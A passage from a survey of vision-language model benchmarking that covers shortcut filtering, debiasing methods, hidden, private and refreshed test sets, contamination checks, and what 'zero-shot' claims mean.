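MMGist's text-only filter can miss questions that a model could learn to answer from similar ones. Brown and colleagues find these with their Test-set Stress-Test, which gives each question a bias score: how well the text-only model does on it after training on other questions in the benchmark. Their pruning method, Iterative Bias Pruning, then works as follows:

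1. Calculate the bias score of every remaining question.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
4. Return to step 1, unless the number of removed questions has reached a set limit.

The scores need recalculating after each removal because the answer frequencies change. If the first batch removed includes many counting questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess for the remaining counting questions.

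Brown and colleagues also made a version by hand, VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote filters for each question type that removed questions with the most predictable answers, such as object sizes close to the average for that type of object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

For the LLaVA-Video-7B model that they had fine-tuned on template questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing questions that are easy to guess will naturally lower the blind score, so the researchers compared the vision-blind gap with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random:

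| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

The choice of questions clearly mattered, but the filters also removed some useful ones. The scores before and after filtering imply that the fine-tuned model averaged about 64 with video and 56 without it on the deleted questions, so the video still raised its score by almost 9 points there.

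Debiasing only partly repaired the benchmark. On the debiased set, fine-tuning raised the score with video by 17.4 points and the blind score, without video, by 11.7, compared with 20.4 and 18.8 on the original set. A developer who trained on the templates could still gain many points on the debiased set without improving the model's vision.

Results for other models varied. The gap for Cambrian-S, a model designed for spatial reasoning, widened from 19.2 to 26.0, while the gaps for models with low blind scores changed little. On MMMU, where the stress test had found few learnable patterns, pruning 100 questions raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range expected from removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues call this comparison a weak control, because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

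### Requiring the supporting answers

Another approach keeps the original questions but makes credit harder to earn. In *MMEVALPRO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista and had graduate students write two more for each. One tests perception of the image, and the other tests the knowledge needed to solve the original question. The resulting benchmark, MMEvalPro, has 2,138 triplets. Under its main measure, genuine accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers all three questions in a triplet correctly. The consistency gap is the accuracy on the original questions minus the genuine accuracy.

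On the MMMU part, the results were as follows:

| | Original questions | Genuine accuracy | Consistency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with images | 54.9% | 25.1% | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o without images | 46.1% | 8.7% | 37.4 |
| Graduate students | 49.2% | 38.1% | 11.1 |
| Random guessing | 26.0% | 1.9% | 24.1 |

The gap between GPT-4o with images and GPT-4o without them is 16.4 points on the new measure, genuine accuracy, instead of 8.8. GPT-4o beat the graduate students by 5.6 points on the original questions but trailed them by 13.0 on genuine accuracy.

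Every model's score falls partly because three correct answers are harder to get than one. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its genuine accuracy would be only 51%.

The students answered 80.7% of the perception questions correctly overall, and 93.6% when they had also answered the original question correctly. GPT-4o answered 63.1% correctly overall and 63.3% when it had also answered the original question correctly, so getting the original question right was no sign that the model had perceived the details in the perception question.

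When a model answers a question correctly but gets the supporting questions wrong, Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that it reached the answer without real comprehension. That inference holds only if the supporting questions are prerequisites for the main one. In one of their examples, GPT-4o found the right formula for an angle but miscounted the triangles in the figure. A person can work out an angle without counting every triangle, so the wrong count does not show that the model guessed the formula.

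The method is also labor-intensive. It required 4,276 new questions and at least three annotators for each triplet, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far it can scale.

### Cleaning the test for the models in the comparison

A fixed filter becomes outdated as models improve. B-Clean, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, avoids this by running the filter again for every comparison:

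1. Give each candidate model the whole benchmark without images, and do not mention that they are missing.
2. Delete every question that at least one candidate answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, then delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Score all the candidates on the remaining questions, with the images.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro but skipped the optional step. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

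| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Many of these deletions may be due to luck. If three models guess independently on a five-option benchmark whose text contains no clues to the answers, at least one of them will be right on about 49% of the questions, and B-Clean will delete all of those questions. With four options, the figure is 58%. Running each model several times, as MMMU-Pro and MMGist did, would save more of these questions from deletion.

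The deletions also skew the remaining questions. B-Clean keeps only questions that all three models answered wrongly from the text alone, so the wording may point away from the right answer, as in VQA-CP. Questions with wrong gold answers are also likely to remain. With images, all three models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing on the cleaned MicroVQA, but this does not mean that they cannot read microscope images.

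B-Clean can discard much of the evidence that images help a model, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show. On the full MicroVQA, the model answered about 717 questions correctly with images and 335 without, a gain of 382. Only about 56 of its correct answers were on questions that remain in the cleaned set. Most of the gain was on questions that B-Clean deleted because another model had answered them without the images.

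GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after cleaning. The new gaps between them are 1.1 and 2.0 points, well within sampling noise for 428 and 514 questions. The more reliable finding is that GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, so adding a fourth model would mean creating a new test.

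### What the filters miss

A filter can catch only the shortcuts that its own models use. MMMU-Pro's text-only filter used four open models from 2024 and kept any question that only one or two of them could reliably answer without the image. It also required the models to answer even when they said they needed the image. Asking a model to guess may lower its text-only score, as it did for GPT-5.1.

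In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a blind score of 47.9% on MMMU-Pro questions with four options. The guessing formula converts this to about 40% with ten options, still about four times the random-choice rate. The true figure may be lower, because wrong answers are probably harder to eliminate with ten options.

Different filters also flag different questions as faulty. Brown and colleagues ran their stress test with a language model and with a random forest, and the two selected largely different questions for removal. The results of MMGist's filters depend on the models used too, and Yuan and colleagues recommend repeating the process as new models appear.

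### Changes in what the test covers

Shortcuts are more common in some types of question than others, so removing the questions that allow them changes the mix of question types. VSI-Bench-Debiased omits 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A model that is good at the easy ones could therefore rank higher on the debiased set without having improved. Brown and colleagues release the set as a separate benchmark, not a replacement, partly for this reason.

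MMGist kept 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of MMMU. Average scores fell by 32.6 points on expert knowledge and 8.6 on visual logic. Many expert questions combine knowledge with an image, and a model with enough knowledge can sometimes answer them without the image. Deleting these questions gives a purer test of vision, but a doctor who wants help with a scan needs a model that can combine vision with medical knowledge.

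### New shortcuts in repaired benchmarks

A repair aimed at the text can leave shortcuts in the images. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 benchmarks using the majority vote of three open VLMs. They replaced either the image or the question with one from another item and checked whether the models still chose the right answer. Given the right image but the wrong question, the models beat the random baseline by 41 points on MMBench. They also beat it on MMMU-Pro and on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that text-only models failed.

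Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have introduced image shortcuts, and describe a cat-and-mouse game that runs from the first VQA dataset to MMMU-Pro. Their results do not establish that the repairs caused the image shortcuts, because the models could already answer some of the original MMMU questions from the image alone. Deleting questions that can be answered from the text alone also leaves a larger share that can be answered from the image alone, even if the repair creates no new shortcut.

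Only four of the 23 benchmarks resisted both substitutions: MME, POPE, V\*Bench and a set of questions about COCO photographs. In MME and POPE, each picture has some questions with the answer "yes" and some with the answer "no", so a model that ignores the question must get some of them wrong. But a good overall result can hide a weak category. The models' text-only score on the whole COCO set was close to chance, yet they did well on its questions about relative location.

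## Hidden, private and refreshed test sets

Anyone can still train on a repaired benchmark's questions once they are public. To demonstrate the effect of such training on text models, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, used HELM-lite, a set of ten language tests with public questions and answers. They trained small versions of BART, a language model from 2019, on nine of the test sets and left out OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

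A version with 69 million parameters beat the best model on the HELM-lite leaderboard in all nine tests. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OpenBookQA it scored zero, while Claude scored 97.2%. Guessing among the answer options would have scored above zero, so the small model probably had not learned to name a valid option.

A leaderboard that averaged the ten tests would have hidden this failure. The small model averages 83.7% even with its zero on the unseen test, while an imaginary model with the best published score on every test would average 76.7%. Readers would notice the problem only if the leaderboard showed the unseen test separately.

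Hasan and colleagues built a worst case by training this model for about 50 passes through the test data so that it would memorise the answers. The method also works on images, as Park and colleagues found when they trained VLMs on MMStar. Benchmark makers have three main ways to guard against this: hiding the answers to part of a public benchmark, keeping a separate test entirely private, or continually replacing the questions.

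| Source of a higher score | Hidden split | Private test from another source | Refreshed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Exposes it if only the public part leaked | Exposes it until the private questions leak | Exposes it if the questions are newer than the model |
| Selection luck | Exposes it | Exposes it if the developers did not use this test to choose | Exposes it |
| Format skill | Misses it | Exposes it if the format differs | Misses it if the format stays the same |
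| Shortcuts and in-distribution training | Misses them | Exposes them if the new source lacks the same patterns | Misses patterns that every edition shares |

### Public and hidden scores on CharXiv

CharXiv and MathVista published their validation answers and kept their test answers private, as MMMU did until February 2026. A model should score higher on the validation set than on the hidden test if it has memorised validation answers, or if its developers tried many versions and published the one with the best validation score.

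CharXiv randomly splits its charts into a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,323. Wang and colleagues scored 24 models on both. The table shows some of the results on the reasoning questions, including the largest differences in each direction.

| Model | Validation | Hidden test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 47.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4V | 37.1% | 33.8% | +3.3 |
| InternVL Chat V1.5 | 29.2% | 28.8% | +0.4 |
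| IDEFICS 2 Chatty | 17.8% | 14.9% | +2.9 |
| SPHINX V2 | 16.1% | 17.7% | −1.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B | 13.9% | 16.0% | −2.1 |

None of the 24 differences is large enough to rule out sampling noise. On the easier descriptive questions, each model's two scores differed by at most 2.6 points.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests for the benchmark's launch, before the validation answers could have spread, so the close match shows that the two sets were about equally hard. It also provides a baseline for later comparisons. The 24 models averaged 0.8 points higher on the validation reasoning questions, so a gap of that size in a newer model would not be suspicious.

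A hidden split can also miss a fairly large leak. If a model's true accuracy is q and it has memorised a share m of the validation answers, then

expected gap = m(1 − q)

because memorising an answer helps only where the model would otherwise have been wrong. For a model with a true accuracy of 80% on CharXiv, the gap must exceed about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from noise. The model would have to memorise about one in six validation answers to produce a gap that large. Choosing the best of 20 similar checkpoints would typically add only one or two points, so a comparison for a single model could easily miss that too. Averaging over many models, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle contests, makes small effects easier to detect.

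### What a hidden split has in common with the public one

A close match between validation and test scores is good evidence against memorised validation answers and large amounts of selection luck, but not against skill with the question format, shortcuts or in-distribution training, because these raise both scores. In CharXiv, the descriptive questions in both sets come from the same 19 templates. A developer could apply these templates to thousands of other scientific charts, train a model on the resulting questions and raise its scores on both sets without seeing any test charts.

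Hidden questions from the same sources as the older chart benchmarks would probably not have revealed the weakness of SPHINX V2, whose score fell by more than half when Wang and colleagues rewrote the benchmarks' questions.

The charts come from public papers, so they remain available even when the answers are hidden. If the test questions are public, a developer can pay people to answer them, or use a stronger model, and then train on those answers. Repeated submissions to a scoring server also reveal some information about the hidden answers, although an algorithm such as the Ladder can limit this.

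Developers can also ignore the hidden test set and report scores from the public part of the benchmark, as some did with MMMU. The hidden set doesn't protect those scores against overfitting. Wang and colleagues even recommend the validation set as the default for CharXiv.

### A company's private test

A private test can avoid the shared source by using new images, new question types and a different scoring method. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one that the company built for its own VLMs, with more than 12,000 samples and over 100 tasks. ByteDance wanted more questions in Chinese, harder questions than those on nearly saturated public benchmarks, and better grading than fixed rules allow.

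To limit overfitting, the team removes duplicates, prefers images that did not come from public web crawls, and periodically changes the tasks and data sources. Language models grade the answers, and ByteDance puts their grading accuracy above 95% on multiple-choice and short answers and above 90% on open-ended ones.

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL had the best result on 38 of 60 public benchmarks but came second on the private test, scoring 59.3 overall to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.6. The private result is more credible than a win would have been, because ByteDance had little to gain from publishing it.

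The result does not show that Seed1.5-VL was overfitted to the public benchmarks. The private test includes a category of unconventional tasks meant to test generalisation, and Seed1.5-VL scored 44.1 there to Gemini's 43.1. An overfitted model should have done relatively badly on those tasks. Seed1.5-VL fell behind mainly in knowledge, reasoning, code and captioning, which ByteDance attributes partly to the model's modest size.

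Another of ByteDance's evaluations, which measured how useful the models' answers were to users of the company's chatbot, gave the opposite ranking. Seed1.5-VL, which had access to search tools, had a usefulness rate of 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A private test can therefore rank models differently from a public test, or from another private one, simply because it measures something else.

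### The costs of keeping questions private

ByteDance uses its private test to track improvements across successive versions of its models, so the test works like a validation set for them, and their scores may include some selection luck. Other companies' models do not have this advantage, because their developers never saw the scores while building them. An independent tester could treat all the models alike. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) mentions SEAL, a benchmark for language models that combines private questions with human evaluation, as an alternative to static tests.

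Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found wrong gold answers and ambiguous questions in 18 public benchmarks because they had access to the items. Nobody outside ByteDance can do the same for its test, or check whether the overall score weights each category sensibly. ByteDance could show the questions to an outside auditor, or publish old questions when it replaces them.

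Testing a closed model makes a private test set less secret, because the tester has to send the questions to a server the model's maker controls. ByteDance tested the competing models this way in April 2025. ByteDance kept the gold answers, but a company that saved the images and questions could write its own answers. Testers can avoid this with open models by running them on their own machines.

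### How LiveXiv makes a new edition

Refreshed benchmarks accept that questions will leak and replace them before the leak matters much. LiveXiv, by Shabtay and colleagues, makes its questions from recent scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, with no human involvement. The procedure for its first edition was as follows:

1. Download 25 papers from each of ten fields in computer science, electrical engineering and biology.
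2. Extract the figures, tables and captions with a document-reading program.
3. Have GPT-4o describe each figure in detail, then write questions and answers from the figure and the description. For a table, GPT-4o receives a picture of it and its contents as text.
4. Give the questions to Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, several times without the images. Drop those that it consistently answers correctly, about 30% of the total.
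5. Show Claude Sonnet the image, question and proposed answer, and keep the question only if Claude agrees with the answer.
6. Turn the remaining questions into multiple choice.

This produced 7,328 questions about figures and 9,000 about tables. In a manual check of a sample, step 5 cut the share of wrong gold answers by 38.5% but also removed 6.15% of the valid questions. The researchers checked 1,000 finished questions by hand and scored 17 models on the verified ones. Scores differed from those on the full set by just over 2 points on average, so the remaining errors had little effect on most results.

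The models that make the questions may still have an advantage. Claude Sonnet scored 75.4% on the figure questions and 83.5% on the table questions, well ahead of the runner-up, Qwen2-VL, at 66.6% and 62.1%. But Claude had also chosen which of GPT-4o's questions to keep, and may have rejected those it misread. Shabtay and colleagues therefore made a second version with the two models' roles swapped. Claude still came first, so its lead did not depend on filtering the questions, although it had a role in both versions. GPT-4o fell four places on the figure questions when it filtered them instead of writing them.

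### Allowing for a harder edition

A lower score on a new edition may only mean that its questions are harder. LiveXiv handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It uses the Rasch model, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

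where θᵢ is the model's skill and βⱼ the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance.

Suppose every question in the first edition has difficulty 0 and every question in the second has difficulty 0.5. An old model with skill 1 would score 73% on the first edition but 62% on the second. A new model that scores 70% on the second edition has a skill of about 1.35 and would have scored 79% on the first. Comparing its 70% with the old model's 73% would wrongly rank the new model below the old one.

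To estimate the new difficulties, the researchers need some old models to take the new test, but not all of them:

1. Sort the previous edition's questions by estimated difficulty and pick a few, from easy to hard.
2. For each one, find the old model whose chance of answering it correctly is closest to 50%. Its results will reveal the most about questions of similar difficulty.
3. Run these models and any new ones on the new edition.
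4. Fit the formula to all the results so far and use it to predict the scores of the other old models.

Shabtay and colleagues found that rerunning three to five models was usually enough to predict the other models' scores accurately, which cut the number of model runs by about 75% to 85%. The method also worked when they switched from papers published in 2010 to recent ones.

The shortcut can hide overfitting. If a model had memorised the first edition, the method would overestimate its skill and predict a high score on the second. The drop in its score would appear only if someone ran it on the new questions. Researchers should therefore always run a suspect model on the new edition, along with old models that could not have trained on either edition, so that they can calculate the suspect model's excess drop.

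### Matching the content of the original

*MMBench-Live* tries to keep editions comparable by making the new questions resemble the old ones. An automated system summarises each MMBench task and the kinds of pictures it uses, such as maps in questions about spatial relations. It then searches for images uploaded within the past year and checks the first ten results of each search. If fewer than seven suit the task, it rewrites the search, up to three rounds.

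For each image, a model writes a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer with tools such as an object detector or a text reader. A language model that cannot see the image then answers the question from the tools' output, and the system discards the question if the two answers differ. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30, and one update produced 5,900 questions. Human checkers found that 96% of the answers they sampled were correct, so roughly 230 of the 5,900 are probably wrong.

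The results are less stable than the 96% might suggest. Six models' average scores on MMBench and MMBench-Live had a rank correlation of 0.83, but for individual tasks the correlation was only 0.43. With just six models, even the 0.83 is a rough estimate. The researchers also made an edition in which models from the Qwen family, instead of GPT-5 Mini, specified the tasks and collected the images:

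| Model | GPT-based edition | Qwen-based edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.10% | 79.97% | −3.13 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.04% | 80.81% | −2.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.41% | 82.45% | +2.04 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.18% | 74.30% | −2.88 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.83% | 72.05% | −2.78 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.85% | 70.73% | −3.12 |

Qwen3-VL-8B rose from third place to first, while every other model's score fell. Qwen3-VL was one of the models used to make the second edition, which may therefore favour images that Qwen models read well. One comparison cannot establish this, and Qwen2.5-VL did not benefit, but GPT-4o's fall on LiveXiv suggests a similar bias. Using several unrelated models to make each edition would reduce the risk.

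### Do fresh questions reveal memorisation?

*MMBench-Live* tested for memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence in its answers on the original questions and on paraphrases. A model that has memorised the original wording should be more confident when it sees that wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in confidence was 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for MMBench-Live.

Qwen2.5-VL came out before anyone generated the new questions, so it cannot have memorised them. The 0.0060 must come from something else, such as slightly awkward paraphrases. Only the remaining 0.0058 could be a sign of memorising MMBench. That change in confidence is larger than chance would readily explain, but it is small, and the test does not show how many answers were affected.

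LiveXiv produced larger changes in ranking. Shabtay and colleagues compared each model's average rank on ChartQA, DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and AI2D with its average rank on LiveXiv. InternLM-XComposer2.5 dropped from 5.0 to 9.5, and the related IXC2-4KHD from 6.3 to 10.5. Phi-3-vision improved from 9.0 to 6.0. The researchers take the drops as a sign of possible contamination in the older tests.

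In-distribution training is at least as plausible an explanation for IXC2-4KHD, since it and the other open models in the CharXiv stress test had all trained on ChartQA's training set. The older scores also came from developers' own publications, while Shabtay and colleagues ran LiveXiv under one set of conditions, so differences in prompts and subject matter could explain part of the change. The comparison is evidence that some rankings did not carry over to new material, but it does not show why.

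*LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents LiveBench, a multimodal test based on news. Its pipeline takes screenshots of more than 60 news sites and forums, and language models write and check about 500 questions a month. After a manual review, the makers keep 100 to 300. GPT-4o grades the answers against a reference answer and scoring criteria.

In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 92.0, GPT-4o mini 91.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.3. The chat version of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, scored 75.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that open models' strong results on older benchmarks partly reflect simple, fixed or leaked questions. However, Qwen2-VL-72B, another open model, scored 85.9, higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 84.5. GPT-4o may also have given higher scores to answers in its own style, and the test set is too small to separate the top three models.

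### Training on the question generator

New questions rule out memorised answers, but an automated pipeline gives every edition the same style. Every LiveXiv question requires an option letter as its answer, and the blind filter removes only questions that Llama-3.1-70B can answer, so patterns that a model could learn from earlier editions may remain. Researchers could measure these patterns with the Test-set Stress-Test from Brown and colleagues by training its text-only model on one edition and scoring it on the next.

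A developer can exploit these patterns without cheating in the usual sense. Shabtay and colleagues publish their code and past editions, so anyone can run the pipeline on other papers and train on the output. At the cost reported for MMBench-Live, generating another 5,900 practice questions would cost $30. If a refreshed benchmark's questions were as predictable as VSI-Bench's, this training would raise scores on every edition, even if the model's vision did not improve. The benchmark's makers would have to change the sources, question types and generating models to prevent this, but those changes would make scores harder to compare over time.

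### Variants of existing questions

Another kind of refreshed test alters old items. Vision-language bootstrapping, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the image, the question or both while keeping the original answer:

1. An image editor adds an irrelevant object, removes one or extends the background.
2. A language model replaces words, rephrases the question or adds relevant or irrelevant context.
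3. InternVL-2, a VLM, checks that the old answer is still correct. If it is not, the system tries again, and after five failures it uses the original item.

Adding an object lowered scores on SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test, by about 4.5 to 6.7 points. Removing one changed scores by −0.6 to +1.3 points. The method can also combine changes to make an easier or harder version of a test. The table shows results on the full development set of MMBench. The easy version removes an object and adds helpful context, and the hard version adds an object and distracting text.

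| Model | Easy version | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 82.4% | 69.0% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the drops may partly reflect contamination, but they also designed the hard version to be harder than the original. Claude's 13.4-point drop could simply mean that irrelevant text distracts it more than it distracts GPT-4o. All three models improved on the easy version, so changing the items did not by itself lower their scores. This does not rule out memorisation, because the correct answer stays the same and a model that recognises an altered item can still benefit from having memorised the original.

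Variants that change the correct answer, as in semantic perturbation, test better for memorisation. In text benchmarks, this can be as simple as changing the numbers in a mathematics problem, an existing approach cited by Shabtay and colleagues.

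## Fair zero-shot comparisons

Hidden and refreshed test sets make the questions harder to memorise, but they do not ensure that two models have had the same practice at the task. Developers often address this by describing a score as zero-shot. The term can mean several things, and readers may infer a stronger claim than the developers intended.

### Four meanings of zero-shot

From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

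1. No examples in the prompt. The model receives each question without worked examples, whatever it trained on. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, use the word this way. They fine-tune language models on a benchmark's own training set, then evaluate them zero-shot on its test set.
2. No test items seen. As far as anyone knows, LLaVA-1.5 meets this standard on GQA, although it trained on GQA's training set.
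3. No training split of the dataset seen. The model may have practised the same task on other data. For *VLUE* (2022), researchers fine-tuned released models on a set of tasks and then tested them zero-shot on data from different sources.
4. No dataset of the same task seen. *Seeing past words* (2020) compares three models on counting questions drawn from the Visual7W dataset. Only ViLBERT, which had trained on nothing but image captions, has the label "zero-shot". The other two had trained on visual question answering, including Visual7W's training set.

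The first claim concerns the prompt and the other three concern training, so a model can meet the fourth and still receive examples in its prompt. The third also doesn't guarantee the second, because a developer may leave out a benchmark's training split and still collect the benchmark's test questions from the web. A strict zero-shot claim therefore has to state all four.

Even when the fourth claim is true, the model may have had relevant practice. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on one visual task changes zero-shot scores on others and finds groups of tasks that improve one another. The claim also depends on how broadly the developers define a task.

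### InstructBLIP's held-in and held-out datasets

An early and unusually clear protocol comes from Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*. They gathered 26 public datasets in 11 task categories, trained the model on 13 "held-in" datasets and tested it zero-shot on 13 "held-out" ones. (The paper's dataset list names only eight held-in datasets, so the 13 probably include the three parts of LLaVA-Instruct-150K and versions of the question-answering sets in which the model writes the question.)

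They held out four whole categories. For the rest, the model had practised the task on other datasets:

| Held-out datasets | Task category | Held-in datasets in that category |
|---|---|---|
| NoCaps, Flickr30K | captioning | COCO Caption |
| VizWiz | questions about images | VQA v2 |
| ScienceQA | questions that need outside knowledge | OKVQA, A-OKVQA |
| TextVQA | questions about text in images | OCR-VQA |
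| GQA, VSR, IconQA | visual reasoning | none |
| MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA, iVQA | questions about videos | none |
| Visual Dialog | conversation about an image | none |
| HatefulMemes | classification | none |

Some of the "none" entries understate how similar the training data was to the benchmark. GQA requires short answers to questions about photographs, much as VQA v2 does, and InstructBLIP received the same prompt for GQA as for VizWiz. InstructBLIP's GQA score is better described as zero-shot in the third sense than in the fourth. Similarly, its training data contained no Visual Dialog examples but included 58,000 LLaVA-Instruct conversations about images.

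A multimodal model's language model may already have been trained on a benchmark's question format, which a list of the multimodal training data would not show. Dai and colleagues built versions of InstructBLIP on FlanT5, which had been trained on many multiple-choice and classification datasets, and on Vicuna, which had been trained mainly on open-ended instructions. The FlanT5 versions scored about 70% on ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions, compared with 60.5% and 63.1% for the Vicuna versions. All used the same image encoder, and Dai and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the language models.

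Dai and colleagues chose the datasets so that no test data would appear in training, but InstructBLIP was better prepared for TextVQA than the table shows. Besides OCR-VQA, it was trained on TextCaps, a set of captions for images that contain text. Although TextCaps is classed as a captioning dataset, it also teaches a model to read text in images.

InstructBLIP improved on BLIP-2, its starting point, on most of the held-out datasets. Although InstructBLIP had never trained on video, its best score on MSRVTT-QA was 25.6%, compared with 17.4% for the best BLIP-2 model. The paper's own results contradict the claim that it set a new record on all 13 datasets, since BLIP-2 scored 68.2% on VSR and the best InstructBLIP model scored 65.6%.

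Dai and colleagues also trained two models on the same datasets without written instructions. Both did about as well as InstructBLIP on the held-in datasets but no better than BLIP-2 on the held-out ones. The researchers conclude that instructions are the key to zero-shot generalisation. Format skill may explain part of the result for the model trained on plain inputs and answers, because most of its tests used instructions. The other model was trained with a label naming the task and dataset, and the researchers also tested it with the task name as a label, so format skill is a weaker explanation for its results.

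The researchers checked each model every 3,000 steps for up to 60,000 steps, or up to 20 checkpoints, and used a single "optimal" one for all the tests. They do not specify which scores they used to choose it. If held-out scores influenced the choice, the results partly reflect lucky selection, even though the model never trained on those datasets.

### Asterisks and model reports

InstructBLIP's protocol describes what one team did with its own model. Readers who compare models from several teams need the same information for every score. Liu and colleagues tried to provide it in their LLaVA-1.5 results by using asterisks to mark datasets that a model had seen in training. Scores without an asterisk are zero-shot in roughly the third sense.

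The asterisks do not cover training on related datasets. On TextVQA, Liu and colleagues mark Qwen-VL's 63.8% but not the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's 61.3%, although LLaVA-1.5 was trained on OCR-VQA and TextCaps, which also involve reading text in images. The asterisks also depend on accurate records of what each model was trained on. Some of Qwen-VL's training data is in-house and not public, so outsiders cannot check whether its unmarked scores should have asterisks.

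More recent reports vary in how much they disclose about their training data. *V-LUMEN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents an add-on memory for VLMs, is among the more detailed. It names the datasets used to train the add-on, including ChartQA, DocVQA, GQA, AI2D and TextCaps, and calls only three benchmarks zero-shot, because their images share no source with that data. However, this claim covers only the add-on's training. The team attached it to Qwen3-VL-2B, whose developers may have trained on data related to those benchmarks. Comparing Qwen3-VL-2B with and without the add-on is still fair, since both versions share that history, but comparing the combined system with another company's model would be less fair.

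ByteDance Seed describes Seed1.5-VL's 3 trillion pretraining tokens by target ability, such as reading text, counting, or understanding video. Readers would need the names of the datasets and splits to identify which of the model's 60 public benchmark scores need a caveat. The team also removed exact and near-duplicate images from its web data. This keeps a web image from appearing many times in training, but finding copies of test images requires a separate comparison with the benchmarks.

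Developers also choose which scores to publish. Madaan and colleagues note that Google evaluated Gemini 1.5 on AI2D, ChartQA, TextVQA and three other benchmarks that it dropped from its Gemini 2.5 report with little justification. Google may have had good reasons to drop them, such as saturation. But without scores on the old benchmarks, readers cannot tell whether the newer model improved broadly or mainly on the new selection.

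### Giving every model the same training

Readers can learn from disclosure that two models were prepared differently, but not how much the difference matters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose removing the difference by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

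Their study covered 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and two text benchmarks, MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r the chance level, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining compute.

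The shared training data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model made three passes over the data. Before training, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Afterwards, both leads were 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had simply been trained more on the tasks. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on the task data, those models gained a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training all of the models on it reduced both leads to 0.6. The researchers also reformatted ARC and HellaSwag, on which the newer models had no significant lead, to list the answer options in the prompt, as in MMLU. The newer models then led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions would not easily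 explain a lead that appears in only one format.

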